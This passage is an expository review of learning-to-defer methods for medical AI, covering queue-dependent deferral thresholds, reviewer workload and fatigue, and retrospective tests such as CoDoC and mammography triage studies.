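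No clinic meets all of these assumptions. If every read took exactly five minutes, the average time to a decision at 11.5% would be about 63 minutes instead of 120. If scans arrived in bunches after each morning clinic, it would be longer. A department that closes at night may never reach a steady average delay, but it can start each day with the previous day's backlog. Different patterns of arrival and reading time change the delays but not the limit of 12 cases an hour.

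A model that gets worse over time can overload a clinic's reviewers even if the number of patients stays the same. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) analyses such a system and finds combinations of arrivals and declining reliability beyond which no threshold policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing indefinitely. The clinic then needs more reviewers, fewer cases or a better model.

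The last column of the table shows the total delay that one more deferral adds by holding up cases that arrive later. When the system defers 11% of cases, this is 12 hours. If an hour's delay for one patient counts as 5 on the scale of the example, the 12 hours count as 60. Adding 20 for the review itself gives 80 for the extra deferral, so the cut-off becomes 4% + 80/2,000 = 8%. The same calculation gives a cut-off of 5.75% when the system defers 10% of cases and 17% when it defers 11.5%.

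### A threshold that moves with the backlog

These cut-offs are based on the average backlog, but a hospital knows how many cases are waiting. If deferrals keep arriving at 11 an hour, one more adds a total of 1 hour of delay when the reviewers are idle, 12 hours when 11 cases are ahead of it and 24 hours when 23 are. The best cut-offs on the chance of model error are then 5.25%, 8% and 11%, respectively. These figures are approximate because the calculation ignores that a system following such a rule will defer less when the list is long.

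Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the exact rule for a language model that answers questions and can pass them to experts. The system pays three kinds of cost:

- an error cost for each wrong answer it accepts from the model
- a review cost for each question it defers
- a holding cost for each question in the backlog, charged again in every round until an expert answers it

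The marginal cost of deferral is the review cost plus the expected increase in all future costs from adding one question to the backlog. The researchers compute it by working backwards from the final round, so it accounts for the system's later decisions. The best rule defers a question when the expected cost of the model's error is greater than this marginal cost. If experts clear every question before the next one arrives, deferral doesn't increase future costs, and the rule becomes Chow's rule.

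Saketos and colleagues express the threshold as an accuracy, and the system defers when the model's chance of being right is below it. The threshold falls as the backlog grows, so the system accepts answers it would have deferred with a shorter backlog. When the backlog reaches its maximum length, the system has to accept every answer, including those most likely to be wrong.

In one simulation, the model alone was right 67.8% of the time. When the experts finished a question in every round, the average threshold was 87.5% and the whole system was right 99.4% of the time. When they finished one in only a fifth of the rounds, the threshold fell to about 27% and the system was right 77.1% of the time. The average backlog stayed below one question in both cases. A hospital that used such a rule and monitored only its backlog would miss the shortage of reviewers, which would show up as extra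 errors in cases that no person had read.

#### Only deferred cases show whether the model was right

The rule requires the model's true accuracy at each level of confidence. The system can learn this only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the answers it accepts. Feedback on a deferred case arrives only after an expert reviews it, which takes longer when the backlog is long.

Selective feedback can make an early mistake permanent. Suppose the model is often wrong at some confidence level but is right by chance on the first few cases that experts review. A system that relies on the average so far will stop deferring such cases, so experts will never review the errors that would correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues tested a system like this on competition mathematics questions. Over 100 runs of 100,000 questions, the share it deferred ranged from 15% to 31%, and its extra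 loss compared with the best possible policy ranged from 11 to 10,658, where a wrong answer counts as 1. Runs that deferred less tended to have higher losses.

Their solution is to act on a pessimistic estimate of accuracy, roughly the lowest value still compatible with the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 questions, 9 correct answers out of 10 give an assumed accuracy of about 15%, and 900 out of 1,000 give about 84%. The system therefore defers often at first and less as evidence accumulates, though it always weighs each deferral against the backlog. The researchers proved that the total extra loss grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of questions. If no confidence level is very close to the threshold, it grows only with the logarithm of that number. No method can do much better in general.

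The most relevant of their tests used MedMCQA, a collection of 187,005 multiple-choice questions mostly from medical entrance and professional exams. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as the confidence score. The score was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%, and below full agreement accuracy barely varied with the score. The penalty was 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for a round of waiting. One question arrived in each round, the expert had a 35% chance of finishing a review in that round, and the backlog could hold eight questions. The table shows the extra penalty over 100,000 questions compared with the best policy for someone who already knew the accuracies.

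| Deferral rule | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the backlog, pessimistic estimate | 100 | 106 |
| The same with a less cautious estimate | 40 | 75 |
| Considers the backlog, uses the average so far | 2,237 | 2,443 |
| Considers the backlog, takes the confidence score at face value | 2,579 | 1,501 |
| Ignores the backlog until it is full, less cautious estimate | 5,248 | 21,832 |

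Ignoring the backlog worsened both models' results more than any other mistake. The size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty for waiting, which is 0.24 per question when the list is full at eight, almost as large as the penalty for a review. In a separate test where the expert finished every question immediately, considering the backlog made no difference.

These tests used the exam's answer key in place of human experts, so the expert answers were always right and took no longer for hard questions. A hospital would have to allow for its reviewers' errors and for the extra time deferred cases take to read. The tests support the method's way of learning accuracies and managing a queue, but they don't show how much a clinic would gain from using the method.

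*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) had already added a congested review queue to learning to defer. In its model, a platform chooses which posts people should check, and their reviews both decide the outcome for those posts and train the algorithm. As in the model of Saketos and colleagues, feedback is selective and delayed. Lykouris and Weng's algorithm learns the classifier itself and also chooses the order in which reviewers see the posts, whereas Saketos and colleagues keep the language model fixed and do not change the review order. Lykouris and Weng compare their algorithm with a plan that uses average arrival and review rates and assumes immediate reviews. The benchmark in the later paper is more realistic because it faces the same queue as the algorithm. For a hospital, control over the order may matter more than the choice of benchmark, because moving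 an urgent scan to the front of the list can protect that patient without changing the threshold for anyone.

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods outside medicine. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026), for example, models a chatbot that passes unresolved requests to human agents.

### Sharing the work among several reviewers

With several reviewers, sending each case to the best person available can lead to avoidable errors. Suppose reviewers A and B each have time for one more case. A would have a 2% chance of error on the first case and 3% on the second, and B would have 4% and 15%. If A takes the first case because it arrived first, B has to read the second, and the expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17. Swapping the two gives 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07. Adding a penalty for using A's time produces the better assignment. With a penalty of five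 percentage points, A's total is 7% on the first case against B's 4%, and 8% on the second against B's 15%, so B reads the first case and A reads the second.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, built a system that assigns cases to reviewers with limited time. One model estimates how likely each person is to be wrong on each case, and it can learn from past cases that only one person reviewed. A solver then assigns the cases to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. They tested the system on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, where it reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. They set the capacities when the system is in use, because people take days off and work different shifts.

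*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) sets the workload limits for each expert and the model earlier, during training. The method can also learn from records in which some experts' answers are missing. According to AlphaGalileo's *Optimising Human–AI collaboration to reduce clinical workload and improve cancer diagnostic accuracy*, the team tested it on chest X-rays and images of bone disease, among other tasks. These tests are more relevant to medicine than the fraud experiments. But limits fixed in training would be awkward for a hospital whose rota changes every week, because the system might need retraining when a radiologist goes on sick leave.

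The method of Wu and colleagues keeps a counter for each person or model and updates it after each case. For a reviewer with a 10% share, the counter rises by 0.9 when the reviewer gets a case and falls by 0.1 when someone else does, but never below zero. The system subtracts a multiple of the counter from its estimate of the reviewer's accuracy, so a reviewer who has recently had a lot of work needs a larger advantage to get the next case. The counter acts as a running estimate of the shadow price.

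One of the paper's tests of this method used images of lymph-node tissue and two simple models. Each model was trained on data from a different hospital, and both were tested on images from a third. At every split of the work, assigning images by their content produced fewer errors than assigning them at random. With an equal split, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark built with advance knowledge of where each model did well and no limits on the split. Both reviewers in this test were models, although another test in the paper used recorded answers from people classifying noisy photographs. The counter keeps the long-run shares right, but it doesn't track how many patients are waiting or for how long.

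*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) uses similar vocabulary for a different problem. Its budget limits how often developers consult experts while training the system, not how many cases reviewers receive afterwards.

### Reviewers who tire and recover

All of the rules above treat a reviewer's hundredth read of the day as being as reliable as the first. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, replace this assumption with a curve. Accuracy rises during a short warm-up and reaches a peak. After that, following n reads, it is

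floor + (peak − floor) ÷ (1 + exp(k × (n − m))),

where m is the number of reads at which accuracy is halfway down and k sets how steep the decline is. In one of their examples, applied to a session of 100 cases, the reviewer starts at 90% accuracy, peaks at 100% after five reads, is down to 85% after about 38 and would be close to 70% after 100. Only deferred cases cause fatigue, and the reviewer starts fresh in the next session.

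Suppose the reviewer is at the halfway point of this curve with 20 reads left. One more deferral moves each of those reads a step further down the curve, which adds about 0.11 expected errors in total. At a cost of 2,000 per error, that is roughly 230, more than ten times the review cost of 20. If fatigue were this steep, a hospital that counted only reading time would defer far too many cases in the middle of a session.

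The researchers' system, FALCON, learns its policy by trial and error in simulated sessions. It considers the image and the number of cases the reviewer has read so far. The user sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases that go to the reviewer, for example 55% and 65% for a coverage of about 40%. During training, a penalty on deferral grows while the system exceeds the upper limit, much as a slot price would, and another penalty grows while the system is below the lower limit. The lower limit is useful for comparing methods at the same coverage. A hospital would have less reason to set one, except perhaps to keep its reviewers in practice.

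Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four existing methods on two sets of photographs and two sets of microscope images. The table gives the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is roughly the average accuracy across all levels of coverage.

| Images | FALCON | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Collagen fibres (MiceBone) | 86.1 | 84.6 |
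| Everyday objects (CIFAR-100) | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Photographs labelled by emotion (Flickr10K) | 64.4 | 63.3 |

The gain on the colon images, the most clinical of the four, was less than one point. Further tests on CIFAR-100 used fatigue patterns that FALCON had not been trained on. FALCON beat the best alternative by about 2.5 points when the reviewer hardly tired and by more than four when fatigue was normal or rapid. When the reviewer hardly tired, splitting the work between person and model was no better than leaving it all to one of them.

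A simulated reviewer, not a person, read these images. It made mistakes at random at the rate given by the curve, so hard images were no more likely to cause errors than easy ones, and no more tiring. Breaks had no effect on it. As a check, the researchers used a decline that Cowley and Gale had measured in 1997 among mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON still did best, but this only gave the simulated reviewer a more realistic curve. Experiments on people are needed to measure how much real reviewers tire.

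*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes a system that learns how a reviewer's accuracy tends to change over a session, without assuming a particular curve. The system can also follow the reviewer's recent record of right and wrong answers. The researchers tested it on CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist. They took the pattern of decline and recovery over a working week from a study of radiology residents, but made the changes larger so that differences between methods would show. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random patient with the finding than to one without it. Compared with an ordinary deferral rule, the system raised AUROC from 0.792 to about 0.837 for a general group of residents, and from 0.774 to about 0.807 for a group in the emergency department. It deferred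 more when the radiologist was accurate and less as the radiologist tired. These gains are probably larger than a real department would see, because the drift was exaggerated.

Their most realistic test replayed the answers of three people who each labelled 200 photographs, in the original order. System accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last of these could be chance. In the simulated version of the same task, withholding all information about whether the person was right reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session people tend to do badly. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit by using the time of day or the number of cases read, without keeping a score for each radiologist. This would also avoid a risk that Mou and colleagues raise, that employers could use such scores to monitor staff.

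Feedback on an individual reviewer matters more when that reviewer departs from the usual pattern, but the system sees a reviewer's accuracy only on the cases it defers. If it classifies a radiologist as tired and stops deferring to them, it can't detect when they recover. The selective feedback problem described earlier let misplaced trust in the model go uncorrected, and here it does the same for misplaced distrust of the reviewer. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a few cases just to get feedback. In medicine, the true answer may also come from a biopsy or follow-up scan weeks or months later, which is too late to detect that a reviewer is tired that day.

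### What a moving threshold means for patients

Suppose the model has a 7% chance of error on each of two patients' scans. The first scan arrives when the reviewers are idle and the cut-off from the queue example is 5.25%, so it goes to a reviewer, who has a 4% chance of error. The second arrives with 11 cases waiting, when the cut-off is 8%, so the model decides. The second patient faces a 7% risk of a wrong result instead of 4% only because the department is busy.

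A fixed threshold doesn't treat the two patients equally either. Both would get a reviewer, but the first would wait about five minutes for a decision and the second about an hour. If delay does harm, the second patient is worse off under either rule, and a fixed threshold also harms everyone who has to wait behind the extra case. A moving threshold reduces the total expected harm by giving some patients on busy days a less accurate decision so that others can have a faster one.

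Moving the threshold on busy days is easier to defend if those days happen by chance, but often they don't. A hospital with too few radiologists has a long list most of the time, so the model would regularly decide cases that a better-staffed hospital would give to a person. Moving the threshold would also hide the shortage, because the waiting list would stay short while errors rose. Anyone able to fill the list on purpose could lower the standard of care for other patients, because a long list changes how the system handles their cases.

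The sample-based methods in the previous section certify selective risk for a particular threshold, so a system that moves between several thresholds needs a bound for each. The most important is the bound for the threshold it uses on its busiest days, when the model decides the riskiest cases. Average selective risk over the year could meet a 5% target even if the risk on busy days was well above it.

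How far the threshold should move depends mostly on how much harm waiting does. For a routine screening mammogram, a delay of a day or two is nearly harmless. The hospital must still stay within its long-run capacity, but it can do so with one fixed cut-off, like the 9% in the budget example, and let the waiting list grow on busy days. Identical cases then get the same kind of reader whenever they arrive. For a suspected stroke, minutes matter, so a threshold that responds to the backlog is much easier to justify. Even then, the department should first try reading the most urgent cases ahead of the others.

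If a hospital lets the threshold move, it should set a maximum chance of error above which the model never decides, however many cases are waiting. With a maximum of 9% in the example, the reviewers must take at least 8 of every 100 cases, and they can finish 12 an hour. If arrivals doubled to 200 an hour, the reviewers would have to take at least 16 an hour and would fall behind at any permitted threshold. The hospital would then have to call in more reviewers or accept longer waits, and either way the staff would know about the shortage.

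## Tests on stored clinical records

A hospital can test a deferral rule without applying it to any patient. It collects past cases for which it has the model's score, the clinician's decision at the time and the eventual outcome, such as a biopsy result. For each case, it uses the model's label if the rule would have let the model decide, and the clinician's recorded decision if the rule would have deferred. Comparing these decisions with the outcomes gives the combined error rate of the model and clinicians, and counting the deferrals gives the reviewers' workload.

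Researchers can replay the same records with hundreds of different thresholds at little cost. But a replay assumes that clinicians would have read the deferred cases the same way if the model had handled the others. It also requires that the hospital found out which patients were ill.

Most of these tests report sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it clears.

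### CoDoC

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) tested a system called CoDoC on mammograms from Britain and the United States and on chest X-rays from Bangladesh. Most of the team worked at Google or DeepMind. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in 2023.

CoDoC chooses between an existing diagnostic model's answer and a clinician's, using only the score that the model gives the image. A hospital sets it up on the same kind of records that a replay uses, without changing the diagnostic model.

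The hospital first chooses the score above which the model calls a case positive (the operating point) and how much weight to give sensitivity relative to specificity. An "advantage function" then estimates, for each score, how much deferring would change the weighted sum of sensitivity and specificity. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for a given operating point, no rule that uses only the score can do better.

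Suppose the old cases include 100 cancers and 10,000 healthy exams (invented numbers). A narrow range of scores just below the operating point contains 5 of the cancers and 200 of the healthy exams, and the model classifies them all as normal. Radiologists had recalled 3 of those 5 women with cancer and 20 of those 200 healthy women. Deferring these exams to radiologists would therefore raise sensitivity by 3 percentage points and lower specificity by 0.2. With equal weights, the advantage of deferring is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.4, so CoDoC defers. If the hospital puts 95% of the weight on specificity, the advantage is 0.05 × 3 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.04, so CoDoC uses the model's result.

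#### Smoothing the scores

Three cancers are very little evidence on which to base a rule. A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that does best on the old cases, but when there are few cancers, many pairs tie. Suppose the model and the radiologists agreed on every old case with a score between 0.20 and 0.30. A threshold anywhere in that range would give the same accuracy on the old cases, but the choice could greatly affect how many exams people read.

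CoDoC instead spreads each old case over the neighbouring scores, a technique called kernel density estimation. The estimated advantage then changes gradually and crosses zero at specific scores, which become the thresholds. The researchers chose how much to smooth using a separate set of cases. With plenty of data, smoothing and threshold search gave nearly identical results. Smoothing did better on a New York dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning. In the British test, the researchers fitted the rule on 243 cancers and used another 955 to choose among versions of it.

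#### British mammograms

The British test used stored exams from 25,856 women at two screening centres in England. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
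| CoDoC with one reader, favouring sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 0.34 |
| CoDoC with one reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% | – |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

The strongest result is in the last row. Sending deferred exams to the usual two readers did slightly better than double reading on both measures, with a third of the reads. Recalls fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The paper's headline figure is a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table give about 20%.

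The results with one reader are less convincing. Dvijotham and colleagues describe CoDoC as more accurate than double reading while using 15% of a single reader's workload. In their table, the version that uses 0.15 reads per exam has slightly better specificity than double reading but finds about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Their statistical test counted a measure as no worse if it fell by less than five percentage points, which is a generous margin for missed cancers.

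#### American mammograms

The New York test used another developer's diagnostic model and 7,074 exams. CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and needed 53% fewer reads. But the exams included only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

A larger American test used 8,981 exams, including 174 cancers, from a community screening centre whose patients were not used to train the diagnostic model. The researchers retuned CoDoC on data from other women at the centre. Depending on the setting, it raised sensitivity from 50.0% to 56.9% or specificity from 88.0% to 91.2%, without a significant loss on the other measure. It also reduced reads by 55%.

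#### Tuberculosis products that deferral could not improve

The Bangladeshi test used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka. Radiologists and five commercial AI products had each flagged who needed Xpert, a genetic test of sputum, and everyone had taken Xpert whether or not they were flagged. For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points over the product alone, with a person reading one in every 2.9, 3.7 and 3.8 X-rays respectively.

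CoDoC did not help the other two products. To find out whether a better rule might have, Dvijotham and colleagues allowed up to ten separate deferral bands and tuned the rule on the same cases they used to test it. Even with these advantages, the rule brought almost no improvement. Both products were more accurate than the radiologists, and no range of scores contained enough cases that radiologists read better for deferral to help.

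A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. A negative result would rule out only deferral based on the score, since a rule based on the image might still find cases suited to a radiologist. Radiologists may also notice diseases other than tuberculosis on these X-rays, but the test did not count those findings.

### Two thresholds in German and Dutch screening

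CoDoC built on the decision-referral study by Leibig and colleagues, who used threshold search. They drew on 1.2 million exams from eight German screening sites and held out two sites for a final test on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams. Because cancers were over-represented, they weighted the results to match a typical screening population.

The percentage given for each threshold refers to the model's performance on a separate validation set. For example, a lower threshold of "97%" means that 97% of the cancers in that set scored above it, and an upper threshold of "98%" means that 98% of the healthy exams scored below it.

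| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams the model correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than the average radiologist overall, but better on the exams it was confident about. At the middle referral setting, with the radiologist deciding the remaining exams, the two together did better than the radiologist alone on both measures.

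With the lower threshold fixed at 97%, moving the upper one from 99% to 95% raises sensitivity from 88.4% to 92.1% and lowers specificity from 95.0% to 92.1%. The share of exams cleared stays at 63.0%. A programme can therefore use the lower threshold to control most of the workload and the upper one to trade missed cancers against false alarms.

For the replay, Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept all of the model's confident answers, including the wrong ones. In the product they had in mind, a radiologist who judged an exam normal would see a warning if the model was confident of cancer, and could overrule the model. Radiologists worked with such warnings in practice in PRAIM, a later study in German screening centres. The replay also compared the system with one radiologist's reading before the consensus meeting, so it did not show an improvement over full double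 reading.

In a 2025 study, Verboom and colleagues used stored Dutch mammograms to test a strategy with a separate measure of the model's certainty. According to Healthcare in Europe, the AI estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. It cleared or recalled a woman only if it was certain, and two radiologists read the other exams. The dataset had 41,469 exams, according to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. The strategy found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 exams, both similar to double reading. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the exams, a reduction of 38%.

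### Clearing exams that nobody reads

The gate-keeper figures given earlier come from *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019). The paper combined 2,652 exams that 101 radiologists had read in nine earlier studies. The software scored each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of normal exams at each score. Clearing exams scored 1 or 2 saves 17% of the workload and leaves 1% of cancers unread, while clearing those scored 1 to 5 saves 47% and leaves 7% unread.

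In ordinary screening, the lower cut-off would clear about a fifth of exams and the higher one about half. Suppose 100,000 women attend and 600 have cancer. If each cut-off leaves the same percentage of cancers unread as in the test, the lower one would save radiologists about 20,000 exams and leave 6 cancers unread, while the higher one would save them about 50,000 and leave 42 unread. Moving from the lower to the higher would therefore leave one more cancer unread for about every 830 exams saved.

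Radiologists would have missed some of those cancers anyway. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues show an example of a cancer with a very low score, and none of the six radiologists who read that exam had recalled the woman. Some of the cancers in the data had been found by touch or ultrasound and may have been hard to see on a mammogram. Clearing exams also prevents false alarms, since the higher cut-off removed 27% of the exams with benign lesions.

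#### Gross, net and adjusted misses

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, count cancers in three ways. The gross count is all cancers among the exams that the software rules out. The net count includes only those that radiologists had caught at the time. The adjusted count subtracts from the net count the cancers that radiologists had missed in the remaining exams but might find if they had fewer exams to read.

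They applied this to 114,229 mammograms from one institution in California, where 864 women had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months. The scores came from Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of cancer within a year. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, shows what share of the previously missed cancers radiologists would have to find to keep the total number of misses the same.

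| Mirai cut-off | Exams ruled out | Gross count | Net count | Cancers missed in the remaining exams | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 | 129 | 23% |
| 0.10 | 56% | 123 | 75 | 100 | 75% |
| 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 | 66 | not possible |

At the highest cut-off, the total number of missed cancers would rise by 75 even if radiologists found every cancer they had previously missed in the remaining exams. At the lowest, they would have to find just under a quarter of those cancers to keep the total from rising. Bernstein and colleagues use 30% as their main illustration, which gives no extra misses at a cut-off of 0.05 and 121 at 0.20. They stress that the true percentage is unknown. It could even be negative if radiologists became less careful. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women if they knew the software had left an exam for them to read.

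The 0.20 cut-off comes from Youden's J, a common statistical rule that maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity. This dataset has about 131 healthy exams for every cancer, so maximizing that sum means leaving one more cancer unread whenever doing so saves more than 131 reads of healthy exams. At a minute per read, 131 reads take a little over two hours of a radiologist's time. Few screening programmes would knowingly choose that trade-off.

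Ruling out exams would also have prevented many false alarms. Radiologists had recalled 9,176 women who turned out not to have cancer. The software would have ruled out the exams of 2,444 of these women at the 0.05 cut-off and 5,803 at 0.20.

### Cancers with no recorded outcome

If a model flags a woman whom radiologists had cleared, she probably had no biopsy at the time. Unless she was diagnosed with cancer during the follow-up period, the test counts her as healthy and the model's flag as a false alarm, even if she had cancer. The length of follow-up therefore affects the measured accuracy of both the model and the radiologists.

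| Test | What counted as cancer | Sensitivity of a single radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| CoDoC, Britain | Biopsy-confirmed within 39 months | 62.7% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Diagnosed within 12 months | 82.9% |
| Leibig and colleagues, final test | Found by screening | 87.2% |
| CoDoC, New York | Positive biopsy within 120 days | 96.7% |

The radiologists and patients differed between these tests, but how each test defined a cancer case probably explains much of the spread in results. Few women have a biopsy within 120 days of a mammogram that a radiologist called normal. A test that counts only cancers confirmed within that limit therefore leaves out most of the cancers the radiologist missed, and it counts a model's correct flags on them as errors. Following women for 39 months reveals more of the missed cancers, but it also counts tumours that were too small to see, or did not yet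 exist, at the time of the exam.

Leibig and colleagues' data include no cancers that both readers had missed. Their replay could therefore show the model detecting cancers that one radiologist had missed and the other had found, but not cancers that both had missed. A trial can measure the latter because clinicians examine the women whom the model flags.

### When more deferral makes things worse

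Deferring a case increases expected errors if the doctor is more likely than the model to get it wrong. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues looked for the point at which such cases start to outweigh the gains from deferring others. They used ultrasound images from 3,652 patients with ovarian tumours, and about 14 doctors had assessed each patient.

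They plotted the joint error of the model and doctors against coverage, the share of cases the model decides. At full coverage the joint error is the model's, and at zero coverage it is the doctors'. Deferring cases at random gives a straight line between the two. With a useful confidence score, the joint error falls as the model defers its most doubtful cases, then rises as it defers more.

The best share of cases for a model to decide depends on how developers train it. One version did best when it decided 60% of cases and another when it decided 95%, so the first sent eight times as many cases to doctors. In tests on ultrasound machines not used in training, doctors and models working together scored about 4% higher than either alone on F1, a measure that combines missed disease and false alarms. Working together also took 75% less of the doctors' time. These figures somewhat overstate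 performance, because Konuk and colleagues reported whichever uncertainty measure gave each model its lowest joint error. The main test also had only 278 patients.

Predicting when a clinician will disagree with the model can also create work. Sanchez, Alford and colleagues (2023), in *AI-clinician collaboration via disagreement prediction*, studied records of 9,775 patients from a Vietnamese hospital where radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI tool called DrAid. The researchers proposed a second model to predict, for each possible finding, whether the radiologist would disagree with DrAid. The software would show the radiologist the likely disagreements and add undisputed findings to the report automatically.

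They did not train this second model. They simulated it with weighted coin flips, which let them vary its accuracy.

| Agreements wrongly predicted as disagreements | Change in radiologist workload |
|---|---|
| 1% | −9.6% |
| 3% | −4.8% |
| 10% | +12.0% |

The share of real disagreements that the predictor caught had much less effect on workload, because disagreements were rare. If radiologists dispute 60 of every 1,000 findings, a predictor that catches 80% of them correctly flags 48. If it also flags 10% of the other 940, it adds 94 needless checks. Any system that looks for rare errors has this problem.

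The exact percentages are less reliable, because Sanchez and colleagues guessed how much effort each click and check would take, and a single radiologist supplied more than 99% of the readings.

### Thresholds that jump

In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) found that a small adjustment to the threshold often changes a clinic's workload more than the clinic would expect. They used 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, and set aside a tenth for testing. They compared two methods that learn when to defer during training with five that estimate the model's uncertainty and defer when it exceeds a threshold.

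Neither learned method had doctors' readings to train on. Both gave deferral a fixed penalty, so the benchmark compares ways of abstaining and does not test whether a system can learn a particular reader's strengths. Wundram and Baumgartner scored each method on the images it did not defer, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on eyes with glaucoma and its accuracy on healthy eyes.

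The learned methods improved at first as they deferred more images, but one got worse above a deferral rate of about 15% and the other above about 40%. Changing the rate meant retraining the model with a different penalty, and slight changes in the penalty could change the rate a lot. The researchers trained ten versions of each method, but few had a high deferral rate.

One learned method mainly deferred images of glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. Accuracy on the remaining images fell, which suggests that it often misread the glaucoma cases it kept. This pattern of deferral might be acceptable if every glaucoma patient then reached a doctor. A clinic that looked only at the deferred cases would see plenty of real disease and might conclude that the system was working well.

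Three of the uncertainty methods worked as intended, becoming more accurate as they deferred more cases. One of them used only the network's output probability. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, became less accurate as it deferred more. It had also done badly in Geifman and El-Yaniv's test on ImageNet.

The uncertainty methods had a different weakness. Tiny changes in the threshold sometimes made the deferral rate jump, in some cases to 100%. This happens when many images have almost the same uncertainty score, so a small change in the threshold affects all of them at once. For one method, the useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place.

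In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 networks to detect whether patients had other illnesses and used disagreement among the networks as the uncertainty score. All 50 agreed on 86% of patients, who therefore had a score of exactly zero. No threshold could separate these patients, so the system could defer either up to 14% of all patients or every patient.

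To address this, Liu and colleagues added a second network that used the 50 predictions and their uncertainty to learn when to defer. This is the method that mainly deferred glaucoma cases when Wundram and Baumgartner later retested it. It had done much better in the original tests. For fluid around the lungs, it deferred 36% of patients, while a learned method without the uncertainty information deferred 69% at the same F1 score on the patients it kept. Liu and colleagues had balanced their data so that roughly half the patients had the disease, whereas glaucoma was rare in the later test, which may explain part of the difference.

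A jump in the deferral rate could quickly overwhelm reviewers. In the queue example, 100 cases arrive each hour and reviewers can finish 12. If a small change in the threshold raised the deferral rate from 10% to 30%, the backlog would grow by 18 cases an hour. Before choosing a threshold, a clinic should use recent cases to plot the deferral rate against the threshold, and avoid any steep part of the curve.

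#### Damaged images and new equipment

Wundram and Baumgartner also added blur and random noise to the test images. Blur made little difference to most methods. With noise, only two of the uncertainty methods still improved as they deferred more. The learned method that favoured glaucoma now deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept the ones it got wrong. The other learned method sometimes deferred fewer images when the researchers lowered the penalty for deferral, so a clinic trying to make it more cautious could have made it less so.

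The researchers then tested the models on photographs from a camera that had supplied none of the training images. No model classified these well enough to make testing deferral worthwhile. Deferring the hardest cases to people can help a reasonably good model, but not one that fails on most cases.

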